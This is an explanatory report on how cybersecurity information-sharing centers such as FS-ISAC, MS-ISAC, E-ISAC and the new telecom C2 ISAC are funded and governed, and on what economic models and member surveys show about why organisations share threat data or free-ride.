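The center's formal governance changed less than its income. An executive committee and the member organisations guide it within its parent, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), according to CIS's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. The same page describes the center as supported "solely" by state, local, tribal and territorial governments. But Gilligan told Cybersecurity Dive that CIS still provided "some subsidies" and would not say how long they would continue.

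### Telecommunications: a second center without the government

In telecommunications, the dispute was about who could hear what companies shared. The older center, the National Coordinating Center for Communications (Comm-ISAC), dates from 1984 and operates inside CISA. On 19 May 2026, AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced a private non-profit alongside it, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC).

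The eight companies' chief information security officers form the C2 ISAC's first board, and Valerie Moon, a former CISA and FBI official, runs it day to day, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). The announcement says that no single company can see every threat. The same reasoning applied to the older center, so it does not explain why the carriers wanted another one.

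Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer and a member of the new board, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government's presence had made companies hesitate to share sensitive information. More people reviewed each message before it went out, he said, and carriers left out activity that looked minor but later proved to be part of something larger. Without officials in the channel, carriers could be "a little more raw and early".

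The carriers can gain from sharing information early. T-Mobile found signs of SIM boxes on its network, devices that criminals use to send spam calls and messages that are hard to block, and told other carriers how to spot them. A SIM box may be on one carrier's network while the server controlling it is on another's, so neither carrier can trace the whole operation alone. But T-Mobile shared its discovery through channels that already existed, which suggests that the older arrangements had not stopped all valuable sharing.

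Rich Baich of AT&T, who chairs the new board, gave IT Brew a different reason in *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*. He said the older center covered many subjects and the carriers wanted one devoted to cyber threats. The companies will stay in Comm-ISAC, partly because it also deals with physical hazards. Baich's explanation is more diplomatic than Clancy's but compatible with it.

The Chinese group Salt Typhoon had broken into nine telecommunications providers, and Clancy said the response had shown how much the companies needed to work directly with one another. MeriTalk's *Eight Telecom Leaders Launch Cyber Information-Sharing Alliance* connected the launch to the Trump administration's withdrawal from cybersecurity partnerships and to doubts about whether Congress would keep supporting them. Clancy thought the renewed 2015 Act gave companies enough legal authority to exchange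 intelligence with the government.

His account matters beyond telecommunications because the carriers are regulated by the Federal Communications Commission, not CISA. They were not afraid, as a utility reporting to E-ISAC might be, that the center's parent would fine them for what they revealed. Apparently, they added reviewers simply because an official might read a message, which made the messages later and blander. Separating a center from enforcement staff would not solve that problem.

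Clancy was also promoting a new organisation when he said this, and neither company has released the messages that the carriers held back. But eight competitors would not ordinarily set up and staff a second center if the first gave them what they needed. Only records of what C2 ISAC's members share can show whether they have become more candid.

The table compares the five arrangements. C2 ISAC's founding announcement did not include a fee schedule, so its payment entries are inferred from its status as a private body set up by the carriers.

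| Center | Who pays | Price to a member | Who may join | Who chooses the board or leadership | Tie to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Member firms | Tiered by industry and size | Financial firms, plus related companies on varying terms | Board elected from the membership | None; regulators stay out of members' channels |
| WaterISAC | Member utilities | Rises with population served | Water and wastewater utilities | Water associations appoint the board | None |
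| E-ISAC | Utilities through NERC, and finally consumers | No separate fee | Grid owners and operators | NERC, whose trustees its member representatives elect | Part of the body that enforces grid standards |
| MS-ISAC | Member governments, with some help from CIS | Tiered, with subsidies for some small localities | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Executive committee and members, within CIS | None; CISA paid until 2025 |
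| C2 ISAC | Presumably the founding carriers | No announced schedule | The eight founders so far, with more to follow | The founders' security chiefs form the first board | None; officials stay outside its discussions |

### What each arrangement gives up

Centers that charge dues need a way to keep small organisations as members. Lower fees help only towns that can pay something, and a center can subsidise only as many members as its other income allows. MS-ISAC's discounts covered about 16 percent of its smallest members. A state can buy membership for everyone, which moves the cost to a larger budget but makes hundreds of towns depend on one decision. In Washington State, for example, a town that valued the warnings highly could still lose them because the state was short of money.

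One advantage of dues is that members usually leave one at a time. If a tenth of FS-ISAC's members decided to quit, its managers would probably see some leave before the rest and could cut costs or improve the service. MS-ISAC's main funder, the government, could withdraw all at once. The government then reduced CISA's own help as well, so the public alternative shrank just when localities needed it. A center that relies on public money risks losing its funding and seeing other public help cut at the same time, because the same change in policy may cause both.

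E-ISAC's assessments avoid both problems because they spread the cost across the industry and no single utility can withdraw. But this means utilities can't threaten to leave, which is the simplest way for a dissatisfied member to make itself heard. They can request measurable results, as the public power groups did, but this gives them less influence because NERC can decline. If NERC published good measures of what E-ISAC achieves, utilities would have a better basis for judging the center than most banks have when they renew their dues.

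Keeping officials out may help members speak more frankly, but it also means the government learns things later. Clancy expects C2 ISAC's members to talk freely first and then "distill" the important parts for federal agencies. A carrier might mention a strange login that it would never have reported to CISA, and another carrier might recognise it. But the carriers will decide what counts as important, so CISA may miss links to other sectors, as it can when a bank refuses to let FS-ISAC pass on its report.

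Smaller carriers could also lose access to information. The Federal Communications Commission warned in January 2026 of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized communications companies, but C2 ISAC's eight founders are among the largest in the industry. Clancy conceded that the center would not be fully effective until it admitted more companies, and it had no timetable for doing so. Until then, small carriers will hear from the founders mainly through the older center, where the founders have said they share less.

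## What economic models predict about sharing and free-riding

The carriers that founded C2 ISAC said they had left information out of their messages because officials were present. Economists have focused on the temptation to free-ride, which would discourage sharing even without officials present. Several models of ISACs start from this problem, but they differ on how serious it is and whether competition makes it worse.

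### Why nobody shares in a single round

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) presents the simplest model. Each member chooses whether to disclose everything it knows or hold something back. Full disclosure gives every other member a gain G, but the disclosing member takes a loss L, which includes its analysts' time and any damage to its reputation and business.

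If there are ten members, with L = 2 and G = 1, and all of them share, each gains 9 from the others and loses 2 by sharing, for a net gain of 7. A member that withholds while the other nine share keeps the full 9. If only four others share, a member gets 4 by withholding and 2 by sharing. Withholding is always better by 2, so in a single round every member withholds and gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, although all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated.

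The example assumes that the tenth report is worth as much as the first. Naghizadeh and Liu also consider reports that overlap, so that each new one adds less. If nine banks have already described the forged invoice, the tenth bank's description might add only 0.2 to each of the others. The report would then add 1.8 in total but cost 2 to produce, so the group is slightly better off without it. Because it is sometimes efficient for a member not to share, a center that counts every quiet member as a free-rider will overestimate free-riding.

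### When sharing replaces spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, look at how sharing affects what firms spend on their own defenses. In their model there are two firms. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and shares a portion θ₁ of the resulting information, and firm 2 does likewise. Firm 1's chance of a breach, P₁, depends on its own spending and on what its partner passes on, θ₂x₂. If a breach would cost it L₁, it chooses x₁ to minimise its expected cost:

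P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

In the simplest case, a dollar of shared spending protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. Suppose two banks would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half. If each now spends x million dollars, it needs x + 0.5x = 10, so it spends $6.67 million. Both banks save a third of their budgets, and neither is harder to break into than before.

Under other assumptions, sharing can make a firm more or less secure. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still comes out ahead because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. A small rise in breaches among a center's members would therefore not prove that the center had failed them.

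Free-riding becomes a problem when the banks can choose how much to share. If the first bank stops sharing, the second must go back to spending $10 million. The first bank still receives half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only $5 million itself. The table shows what the first bank pays for the same level of security in each case.

| | The other bank shares half | The other bank shares nothing |
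|---|---|---|
| First bank shares half | $6.67 million | $10 million |
| First bank shares nothing | $5 million | $10 million |

Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither firm would gain by changing only its own, is for both to share nothing. (The inequality in their proposition is reversed, but they clearly state in the text that a firm's costs rise with its own sharing.) Their conclusion is a little too strong, because in the right-hand column a bank whose partner shares nothing pays $10 million whether or not it shares, so it has no reason to stop sharing.

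In this model, sharing hurts a firm only because it lets the firm's partner spend less on security. That is a rather weak reason to withhold information, since a bank's lawyer worries about lawsuits and bad publicity, and probably not about a rival's security budget. But Gordon and colleagues deliberately excluded rivalry to look for subtler barriers, and they show that free-riding can arise even between firms that don't compete. They also find that firms spend too little on security even when sharing is mandatory, because neither considers the protection its spending gives the other.

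### Does competition help or hinder sharing?

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put the rivalry back and reach a surprising result: competition can increase sharing. Two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to invest in security (t) and how much to share (s, between 0 and 1), and then they set prices (p). Firm i sells

qᵢ = aᵢ − b₁pᵢ + b₂pⱼ + Bᵢ

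where aᵢ is its basic level of demand, b₁ measures how many customers it loses by raising its own price, and b₂ measures how readily customers switch between the two firms. Bᵢ is the effect of security on demand:

Bᵢ = tᵢ − ktⱼ + dtⱼsⱼ − g(sᵢ, sⱼ)

A firm's own investment attracts customers, while its rival's investment draws some away (k). The term with d represents reassurance, since customers may trust a firm more if they know it gets security information from its rival. The last term, g, is the business a firm loses if information it shared leaks.

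When d is positive and k is small, a firm that shares more increases demand for its rival's product. The rival raises its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. Firms benefit most from this weaker price competition where customers switch easily, so they share more as competition gets tougher. Larger firms also share more. One firm's sharing leads the other to share and invest more, whereas in the model of Gordon and colleagues it leads the other to spend less.

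Customers pay for some of this through higher prices, although Gal-Or and Ghose find that society still gains overall. A center that set sharing levels to maximise its members' joint profits would choose more sharing than the firms would separately, but less than is best for society. If the firms also used the center to fix prices, the harm could outweigh the benefit, which supports the antitrust rules FS-ISAC imposes on its members.

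The result depends on customers noticing that a firm shares information. If d is negative, neither firm shares anything. FS-ISAC removes the sender's name and limits who sees its alerts, so a depositor is unlikely to learn that her bank reported a forged invoice. Security vendors, an example Gal-Or and Ghose use, fit the assumption better because a large corporate customer might well ask a vendor whether it exchanges information with others in the industry.

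They also show that their result can weaken or even reverse when firms pay contractors for security based on how much they sell. Information shared by one firm then lowers its rival's cost per sale, so the rival can cut its prices. If this effect is large enough, more sharing by one firm makes the other share less, as in ordinary free-riding.

Naghizadeh and Liu include rivalry among the costs of disclosure in their model. A competitor could use a bank's admitted weakness to win its customers. A bank that knows how to stop an attack might also keep quiet in the hope that a rival will suffer it. They assume that these costs exceed any trust the bank gains by being open. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) likewise assumes that a bank loses more from its own disclosures than it gains from its rival's. Both papers therefore assume that competition hinders sharing rather than deriving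 it as a result.

The disagreement is about how a bank is affected when attackers break into its rival. If worried customers switch to the bank, it profits from having withheld information. If they lose confidence in online banking altogether, it loses too. *Shall we collaborate?* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016) reports that a model by Khouzani and colleagues allows for both effects. Which effect is larger probably depends on the attack. A stolen customer list embarrasses one bank, while a fraud that works on every bank's payment app could frighten everyone's customers.

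Sectors whose members do not compete offer a rough test. Water utilities in different towns, for example, cannot take each other's customers. If rivalry is the main obstacle to sharing, utilities should share more with WaterISAC than banks share with FS-ISAC. If the mechanism Gal-Or and Ghose describe is strong, utilities should share less. The comparison would need care, because many small utilities have nobody with time to write a report.

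### When a report pays its sender

The dilemma is milder when a member benefits from its own report. In the simulation by Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues, organisations depend on one another's services, so an attack on a supplier damages its customers however well protected they are. A bank that warns its payment processor therefore also protects itself. In the ten-member example, suppose the warning saves the bank 3 by keeping the processor running. Reporting costs 2, so the bank would do it without any rule or reward. It has no such reason to warn a credit union whose services it doesn't use.

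In Liu and colleagues' model, members get a different private return from sharing, because a bank's own report comes back combined with other members' reports, which makes it more useful. This is plausible, since a center can tell a bank that a suspicious web address it reported belongs to a campaign that two other banks have seen. The bank's chance of fending off an attack depends on t(1 + r)/A, where t is its spending on security tools, r is the information it receives and A is its assets. Information therefore multiplies the value of the tools instead of replacing them, so a bank with no tools gains nothing from even the best warnings.

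They then compare three ways to charge for membership. If membership is free, either no bank shares or only one does. Suppose a large bank finds it worthwhile to send reports until the total reaches eight, and a small bank until the total reaches five. Once the large bank has sent eight, the small bank has no reason to send any.

If fees and the information delivered both rise with assets, free-riding can continue, and the large bank may even become the free-rider because it receives so much that it can leave the reporting to the small one. This scheme fits FS-ISAC only loosely, since dues there rise with size but the credit union gets the invoice warning too. In the third scheme, members pay according to how much information they request, and the top fee rises in step with the total available. New reports then make access more expensive without leaving members any better protected, so nobody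 shares.

None of the three schemes rewards members for what they contribute. Liu and colleagues point out that a center can't easily fix this, because it would have to know how much a member had withheld.

### How repetition can sustain sharing

ISAC members deal with one another for years, so a member that withholds information today may be worse off later. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a member puts on next period's payoff. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

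Return to the ten members. Suppose they agree to share, and to stop for good once they detect anyone withholding. Let q be the chance per period that they detect a withholder. A member that always shares gets 7 every period, which is worth

7 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 7/(1 − δ)

A withholder gets 9 in each period until the others catch it, and nothing after that. It reaches the next period uncaught with probability 1 − q. The value of withholding, W, is therefore

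W = 9 + δ(1 − q)W, which gives W = 9/(1 − δ + δq)

Sharing is at least as good when 7/(1 − δ) ≥ 9/(1 − δ + δq). Multiplying out gives 7δq ≥ 2(1 − δ), and so

δ ≥ 2/(2 + 7q)

A discount factor of 0.22 is enough if the members always catch a withholder, but they need about 0.74 if they catch one only a tenth of the time.

These figures alone suggest that free-riding would hardly be a problem. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year (an annual discount factor of about 0.91) would keep sharing even if the others had only a 3 percent chance each year of detecting that it had stopped, or about once in 35 years.

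One thing the formula leaves out is false accusation. A member's secrets are hard to see from outside, so a monitor has to rely on signs such as stolen data for sale. It may notice a breach before the victim does and take the victim's silence for concealment. Suppose each honest member has a 1 percent chance per period of being wrongly accused, and any accusation ends the sharing. The same comparison then gives

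δ ≥ 2/(2 × 0.99¹⁰ + 7 × 0.99⁹ × (q − 0.01))

| Chance per period of catching a withholder | Discount factor needed, no false accusations | Discount factor needed, with false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 50 percent | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 10 percent | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 1 percent | 0.97 | No value is high enough |

In the last row, honest members attract as many accusations as withholders do, so they gain nothing by being honest. False accusations would also end the sharing among ten honest members after about ten periods on average. For members with a discount factor of 0.9, this cuts the average payoff from 7 to about 3.8.

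Naghizadeh and Liu show that milder punishments can do much better. They apply folk theorems, which state the conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. Under these punishments, a suspected member gets less for a while and the others get more, so one mistaken accusation does not destroy the center. They assume a monitor catches withholding more than half the time, although the argument for a public monitor holds as long as it flags withholders and honest members at different rates. They do not say how patient members must be, and they assume monitoring is free.

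Members can also do without a monitor by telling one another whom they suspect. In Naghizadeh and Liu's version, a member's payoff does not depend on what it says about the others, so it has no reason to lie, but no strong reason to tell the truth either. Among real competitors, a bank might gain by accusing a rival and so cutting off the warnings that rival receives.

The formula also assumes that the center is permanent. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that it will close, a company with a discount factor of 0.91 should put a weight of only about 0.73 on next year's sharing, just below the minimum needed to make sharing worthwhile at a 10 percent detection rate. Doubts about a center's funding could therefore discourage sharing well before the money runs out. The person who decides what to report may also think less far ahead than the company does, especially if she expects to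 change jobs.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation. If every member expects the others to withhold in every period, each does best to withhold too. The theory shows that ten patient members could share, but it does not explain how they would come to expect sharing from one another.

### How free-riding can spread

Members may also simply react to what they received last year. *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, by Naugle, Silva and Aamir, uses system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities affect one another over time. In an invented example of why feedback matters, ten members share, but each will continue only if enough others do. The most demanding needs nine others, the next needs eight, and so on down to one member that would share alone.

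All ten can go on sharing indefinitely. Then the member that would share alone leaves because of a budget cut. Each remaining member now sees only eight others sharing, so the one that needs nine stops. The next year the one that needs eight stops, and after nine years nobody is sharing. If the most demanding member had left instead, the other nine would have carried on. Losing one member can therefore have no effect on the others or end all sharing, depending on which member leaves, even though the number of members falls by one in both cases.

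### Expulsion, quotas and tiers

The threat to stop sharing permanently isn't very believable. After catching a withholder, the nine honest members could still get 6 each by sharing among themselves, and they would have to give that up to punish one firm. They lose less by expelling the withholder, because they give up only the reports it wasn't sending anyway. The withholder still loses everything it received, so the discount factor that keeps a member honest is the same as before. Expulsion is also the natural punishment for a club good, since the center can already exclude outsiders.

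A member can avoid expulsion by sending many reports that do it no harm and withholding the embarrassing ones. Few centers would expel a bank on suspicion of hiding one intrusion if it also sends them forty malicious addresses a month. A wrongly expelled member loses warnings it paid for and, like any firm without warnings, may give attackers a route into the other members.

A center can enforce a contribution rule, such as a quota of 20 indicators a month, by counting what arrives, without having to prove that anyone is hiding something. But a bank can fill its quota with stale indicators copied from an old public blocklist. If this lowers the bank's payoff by 0.1, to 8.9, the bank still does almost as well as it would by openly free-riding, and the other members have to sort through the stale indicators. A quota also punishes a credit union that has nothing to share because nobody attacked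 it that month.

The center could instead count only indicators that other members later find in their own networks. This would exclude stale indicators, though two banks could agree to confirm each other's. It would also give more credit for reporting common attacks, which many members see, than for reporting an attack aimed at four banks, where an early warning may be more useful.

Under tiered access, members that contribute more receive more. If the center could identify withholders immediately, a mild penalty would be enough. Cutting a withholder's access by a quarter would reduce its payoff from 9 to 6.75, less than the 7 it gets by sharing, so the member would share even in a single round. If the chance of detection were only 10 percent, a withholder would still expect a payoff of 8.1, even if the penalty were losing all access. The center would then have to rely on repeated dealings,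 as it does with expulsion.

Members can game contribution-based tiers by sharing just enough to reach the top one and saving their best information for private conversations. Tiers are also wasteful, because the center withholds warnings that it could send to more members for almost nothing. FS-ISAC's fee tiers do not reward contributions in this way.

### Subsidies and insurance

A center can also pay for reports, and members could fund this themselves. Suppose each of the ten members pays dues of 2.1 and gets 2.1 back for sharing. A member that shares still gets 7, while one that withholds gets 6.9. Sharing is now the better choice even in a single round, without outside money or the threat of later punishment.

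But a payment of 2.1 for a report that costs 0.1 to invent encourages false reports. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives could even encourage breaches, and paying members for each break-in they report could easily be one of them. Subsidising equipment is safer because an intrusion sensor that sends its data automatically gives a town less choice over what to report. The town could still put the sensor on a part of its network where nothing happens.

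Gordon and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme in which each member would pay for the other members' actual losses and receive a fixed sum equal to what those losses would average if everyone behaved ideally. In the ten-member example, if the gains are treated as losses avoided, a report cuts the other members' losses by 9, which cuts the sender's charges by 9. Sending the report costs 2, so the member shares. If everyone behaves ideally, the charges and payments cancel out on average.

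The payments may not cancel out in any given year. If one bank lost $5 million, the other nine would each owe $5 million. The center would also have to know every member's chance of a breach, and a bank could exaggerate its losses to hurt its rivals. Liu and colleagues reject a similar system of fines because firms would refuse to join and victims who received the money might neglect their defenses or even invite attacks.

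Their alternative is insurance, in which members would pay a premium instead of dues and draw on the pool after a breach. The premium would equal the average expected loss across all members, so a bank could lower its own premium by helping the others avoid attacks. Because a small bank would be paying for larger banks' losses, large members would compensate small ones. If a large bank expected to lose 10 without insurance and a small one 2, the large bank would pay the small one half the difference, or 4.

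Liu and colleagues claim that the premium leads members to share as much as is best for the whole group. It does not in the ten-member example, because a report that saves the others 9 lowers the average loss, and therefore the sender's premium, by only 0.9 but costs the sender 2. The claim also does not follow from their equations, which use one symbol for two different levels of spending on security tools, one for a planner who counts every loss in full and one for a member that bears only a fraction of each loss.

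That fraction makes neglect of security the most likely abuse. In a pool of 100 members, a bank that spends enough to prevent $1 million in expected losses sees its premium fall by only $10,000, so it has an incentive to neglect its defenses and let the pool pay. The simulation in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* does not address this problem. It follows 100 firms over 120 months and finds that losses decline under the plan, though they can be higher in the first few months because premiums take money away from tools. But the simulated firms share information once they have insurance, so the result shows the benefit of sharing, not whether insurance would lead firms to share.

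Insurance does have a simpler advantage, because a bank has to reveal a breach to claim for it. This could expose incidents that banks would otherwise hide, though probably late, and it would not expose failed attacks.

### Making reporting compulsory

A legal duty to report seems the most direct remedy. In Gordon and colleagues' model, more sharing always reduces total costs, provided that enforcing it costs nothing. If enforcement is imperfect, the penalty must be large enough to make up for undetected concealment. If an auditor catches one concealment in ten, a fine must exceed 20 to outweigh a reporting cost of 2, before accounting for false accusations.

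Laube and Böhme studied duties to report breaches to an authority. According to Naghizadeh and Liu's summary of that study, audits and penalties make society better off only under certain conditions, including that firms depend heavily on one another and that disclosure costs are low. The second condition is awkward because firms with low disclosure costs least need to be forced to report. Other firms also learn nothing from the reports unless the authority passes the information on.

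The easiest way for a company to evade a reporting duty is to avoid looking for breaches. If it never investigates an odd login, it has no breach to report, so a harsh penalty could discourage it from investigating. It can also wait until the deadline and have a lawyer write the shortest account the rule allows. That account would satisfy an auditor, but other companies need early, uncertain details. Clancy said carriers had stopped sending those details when officials might read them.

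### What the models cannot settle

The payoffs in the ten-member example are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If sharing reduced a member's payoff by 8.9 instead of 2, universal sharing would still be better than none, but only by 0.1 per member. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the discount factor would have to be about 0.999 to sustain sharing. None of the four main models includes measurements of the sender's loss from a report or the other members' gain, so none can show whether sharing at a real center would be easy or very hard to sustain.

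The models also measure how much information members share, but not when it arrives. A report that reaches a bank an hour before a forged invoice would count the same as one that arrives a day after it. A member could share everything and still be useless to the others if its lawyers took a week to approve each message.

These models treat firms as the members, but the people who share information are analysts who may have known one another for years. Gordon and colleagues mention such friendships but leave them out because they consider them unpredictable and short-lived. That is reasonable in a model of formal agreements, but an analyst may call a friend at another bank even when a strict calculation would favour silence.

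The fact that members share is weak evidence for any particular model, because they might share out of fear of expulsion, dependence on one another, a wish to reassure customers or a liking for their counterparts. Records of who contributes would be more informative. If Liu and colleagues are right about free membership, one or a few members should supply nearly everything. If the threat of detection keeps members honest, they should most reliably report the incidents that others would probably discover anyway.

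## What surveys and participation records show about members

Surveys and participation records give some idea of how much real members contribute and why many contribute little, but they do not provide the payoff values missing from the economic models.

### The Swiss survey

The most detailed survey, *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), covers MELANI-net, the closed user group of the Swiss national ISAC. Its 424 members were senior managers in charge of cybersecurity at banks, power companies, government bodies and other operators of critical infrastructure. They had to pass background checks, but sharing was voluntary. When a member posted about a threat on the internal message board, others could comment, and those who wanted details met in person, sometimes over lunch.

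The survey ran from 12 October to 1 December 2017. The center's deputy head emailed members a link to an anonymous questionnaire, and 262 replied, a response rate of 62 percent. Many skipped some questions, so the main results are based on 188 people, or 44 percent of the membership.

Mermoud and colleagues measured how often members offer information of their own, which they call frequency, and how often members comment on what others have shared, which they call intensity. They calculated frequency by averaging members' ratings of five statements, such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They measured intensity on a seven-step scale from "never" to "every time".

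The average frequency score was 2.68, slightly on the "disagree" side of neutral. Intensity averaged 2.34, between commenting at fewer than 10 percent of opportunities and at about 30 percent. Members who did not answer the survey probably participated even less. If all 184 members without a frequency score had chosen the lowest answer, the average for the whole center would have been 1.95.

### Effort, reciprocity and trust

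The questionnaire also covered six beliefs that might explain why some members share more than others. The table compares members who differed by one point on the five-point scale for one belief but were otherwise alike. The results for intensity do not convert directly into points, so the last column shows them as probabilities. If a member has a 50 percent chance of commenting more than a given amount, such as "rarely", the column shows the chance for a member who scored one point higher on that belief.

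| Belief | Difference in frequency score | Chance of commenting more than the given amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | −0.23 | 31 percent |
| Others will help me in return | +0.22 | 66 percent |
| Sharing is useful and reduces risk | No clear difference | 64 percent |
| My colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | +0.30 | No clear difference |
| Sharing will bring me better pay or job security | +0.24 | No clear difference |
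| Sharing improves my reputation | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only beliefs about effort and expected help mattered for both measures. But a full point is a large gap between two members. If they differed by a more typical 0.65 points (one standard deviation) in how laborious they found sharing, their frequency scores would differ by only about 0.15, a fifth of the usual spread.

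Few members expected a raise or a bonus for sharing, but those who expected one shared more often. This link was strongest among members who doubted their colleagues' knowledge. It almost disappeared among members whose confidence in that knowledge was one standard deviation above average, perhaps because they already expected to learn something. Neither industry nor length of membership made a clear difference to how often members shared once the analysis controlled for these beliefs.

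### One survey, two papers

*Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, by Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, is based on the same survey. The dates, the 424 members, the 262 replies and the average scores all match, so citing both papers as independent evidence counts the same people twice.

Two of the beliefs in the second paper, a working paper, also have names that could mislead. "Value of information" combines three statements about whether sharing is useful and reduces risk. None of them concerns the quality of the information a member received, and the published article calls the same belief "attitude". "Institutional barriers" combines four statements about time and effort, such as "It is laborious to share knowledge in the community".

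The working paper concludes that ISACs need better institutional design. They may, but the survey answers don't establish this, because a manager with two staff could agree that sharing takes too long even if the center were perfectly run. The published article is more careful and leaves the source of the effort to later research. The working paper also claims that its main factors explain about 68 percent of the variance in the sample. That figure appears to come from an analysis of how closely the answers to related questions cluster together, not of how much of the variation in sharing the factors explain.

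"Trust" needs similar care. The four statements used to measure it concern whether colleagues' knowledge is reliable, effective and useful. The researchers dropped a fifth, that colleagues would not take advantage of what a member shared, because it did not fit statistically with the rest. The survey therefore measures confidence in other members' competence and provides little evidence about the fear that a rival will exploit an admission.

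It is also uncertain whether managers' beliefs about sharing affect how often they share, or the reverse. A manager who shares often may get help and so come to expect it, while one who never shares may call it laborious as an excuse. Mermoud and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can only show association, and they call for experiments. A center could run one fairly cheaply by giving half its members a shorter reporting form for six months and comparing what the two groups send.

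They also expect their findings to apply outside Switzerland, because reciprocity and trust are basic human traits. That is a reason to expect similar motives elsewhere, but not effects of the same size. The working paper describes Switzerland as an ideal environment for sharing, with high trust in institutions and little corruption.

### Why firms stay out

A survey of members misses the firms that never joined. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers* (Koepke, 2017), an MIT working paper, examines why firms do or don't share information. It draws on earlier research and interviews to identify eight kinds of incentive: awareness of threats, legal protection, compatible technology, lower costs, management support, useful information in return, better performance and access to other people's expertise. The eight barriers are largely the opposites of these incentives. For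 example, a firm might improve its image by sharing or damage it by revealing a breach.

Koepke then surveyed security chiefs and their staff to find out which barriers mattered most. Legal concerns came first for 56 percent. When respondents ranked the obstacles to working with others, 40 percent put establishing trust first. However, only 25 people replied, and the trust percentages suggest that 15 of them answered that question, so the 40 percent would be six people.

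Membership was most clearly related to firm size: nine of the 14 firms with at least 1,000 employees belonged to a sharing organisation, while none of the 11 smaller firms did. The most common reason for not joining was doubt about the quality or usefulness of the information. When asked which organisational problem would most discourage membership, 40 percent of respondents chose a lack of people to handle the data and another 20 percent chose a lack of money. Only 20 percent considered it very or extremely important that a center not require them to share, so requiring members to share might deter fewer firms than expected.

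Differences between the surveys may explain why the Swiss results suggest that effort is the main obstacle and the American results suggest that law is. The Swiss questionnaire had no statement about lawsuits or disclosure, so legal fears could not appear in its results. Legal review also takes time, and a manager who waits a week for a lawyer's approval might reasonably agree that sharing takes too long. Koepke surveyed mostly outsiders, who had not yet settled the legal questions that come with membership.

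The announced findings of newer member surveys concern threats and security priorities. Health-ISAC (2026) surveyed nearly 250 health executives and security professionals, and RH-ISAC (2025), the retail and hospitality center, surveyed nearly 200 security leaders. Neither announcement reports what members contribute or why they hold back. An older McAfee survey of 500 security professionals found that 42 percent were active in sharing initiatives, according to FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data*.

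### How few members post

People may exaggerate how much they share, so records of what they did are more useful than surveys. The most detailed records come from Luxembourg's national computer incident response center, which runs a sharing community on MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat information. Its members do much the same thing as ISAC members, though the community is not an ISAC. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David et al., 2022) examined the community's whole history up to February 2022.

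Of 1,908 organisations, 1,423 (about 75 percent) had never contributed anything to the wider community. The other 485 had posted 39,639 "events", each of which describes a threat and lists its indicators. Ten organisations supplied two-thirds of the events, and the largest contributor supplied 19 percent. The remaining 475 contributors averaged about 28 events each.

The contributions roughly follow a power law. If P(x) is the share of organisations that posted more than x events, then

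P(x) ∝ 1/x^0.54

If the threshold for events posted is raised tenfold, the number of organisations above it falls by a factor of about 3.5. Nine organisations had posted more than 1,000 events, so by this ratio about 31 would have posted more than 100 and about 108 more than 10. Among those that contributed at all, there was no obvious line between active members and free-riders, so a center that wanted to reward contributors would have to choose a somewhat arbitrary cutoff.

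Organisations with more user accounts did not necessarily contribute more events. The largest contributor had eight accounts and the next largest had two, while an organisation with 56 came ninth. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of a company, but a couple of keen analysts, perhaps with some automation, seem able to contribute more than a large team.

A count of events can overstate or understate a member's contribution. Some organisations uploaded years of their own records when they joined, so a high total may partly reflect that backlog. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) objects to judging members by volume at all and proposes assessing the quality of their indicators.

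An organisation that never posts to everyone may still share a lot in private. Gillard and colleagues could not see exchanges within closed sub-groups. *CTI Networking Report 2024* (Chi, 2024), a survey by the security vendor Pulsedive, found that practitioners strongly preferred direct messages and small trust groups. Members of the Swiss center could share with its staff only, with selected peers from their industry or with everyone, so a manager who always chose the staff would appear to the other 423 members to share nothing.

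American centers publish much less. RH-ISAC (2026), a partial exception, reported that 96 percent of members were "engaged" in 2025 and 59 percent actively shared intelligence, with nearly 20,000 shares in total. If the 59 percent refers to its 333 core members, about 196 organisations shared roughly 100 items each, or two a week. But the average doesn't show how evenly they shared. If ten members supplied two-thirds of the items, as in Luxembourg, the rest would have shared about 36 each.

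FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* announcement lists over 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, and Health-ISAC announced that it had issued more than 1,300 targeted alerts. Neither announcement gives the share of members that contributed. Alert counts measure the output of a center's analysts, and the same total could draw on contributions from five members or five hundred. RH-ISAC's announcement does not break its figure down by firm size, so the best evidence on size is still Koepke's small sample, which covers joining but not posting.

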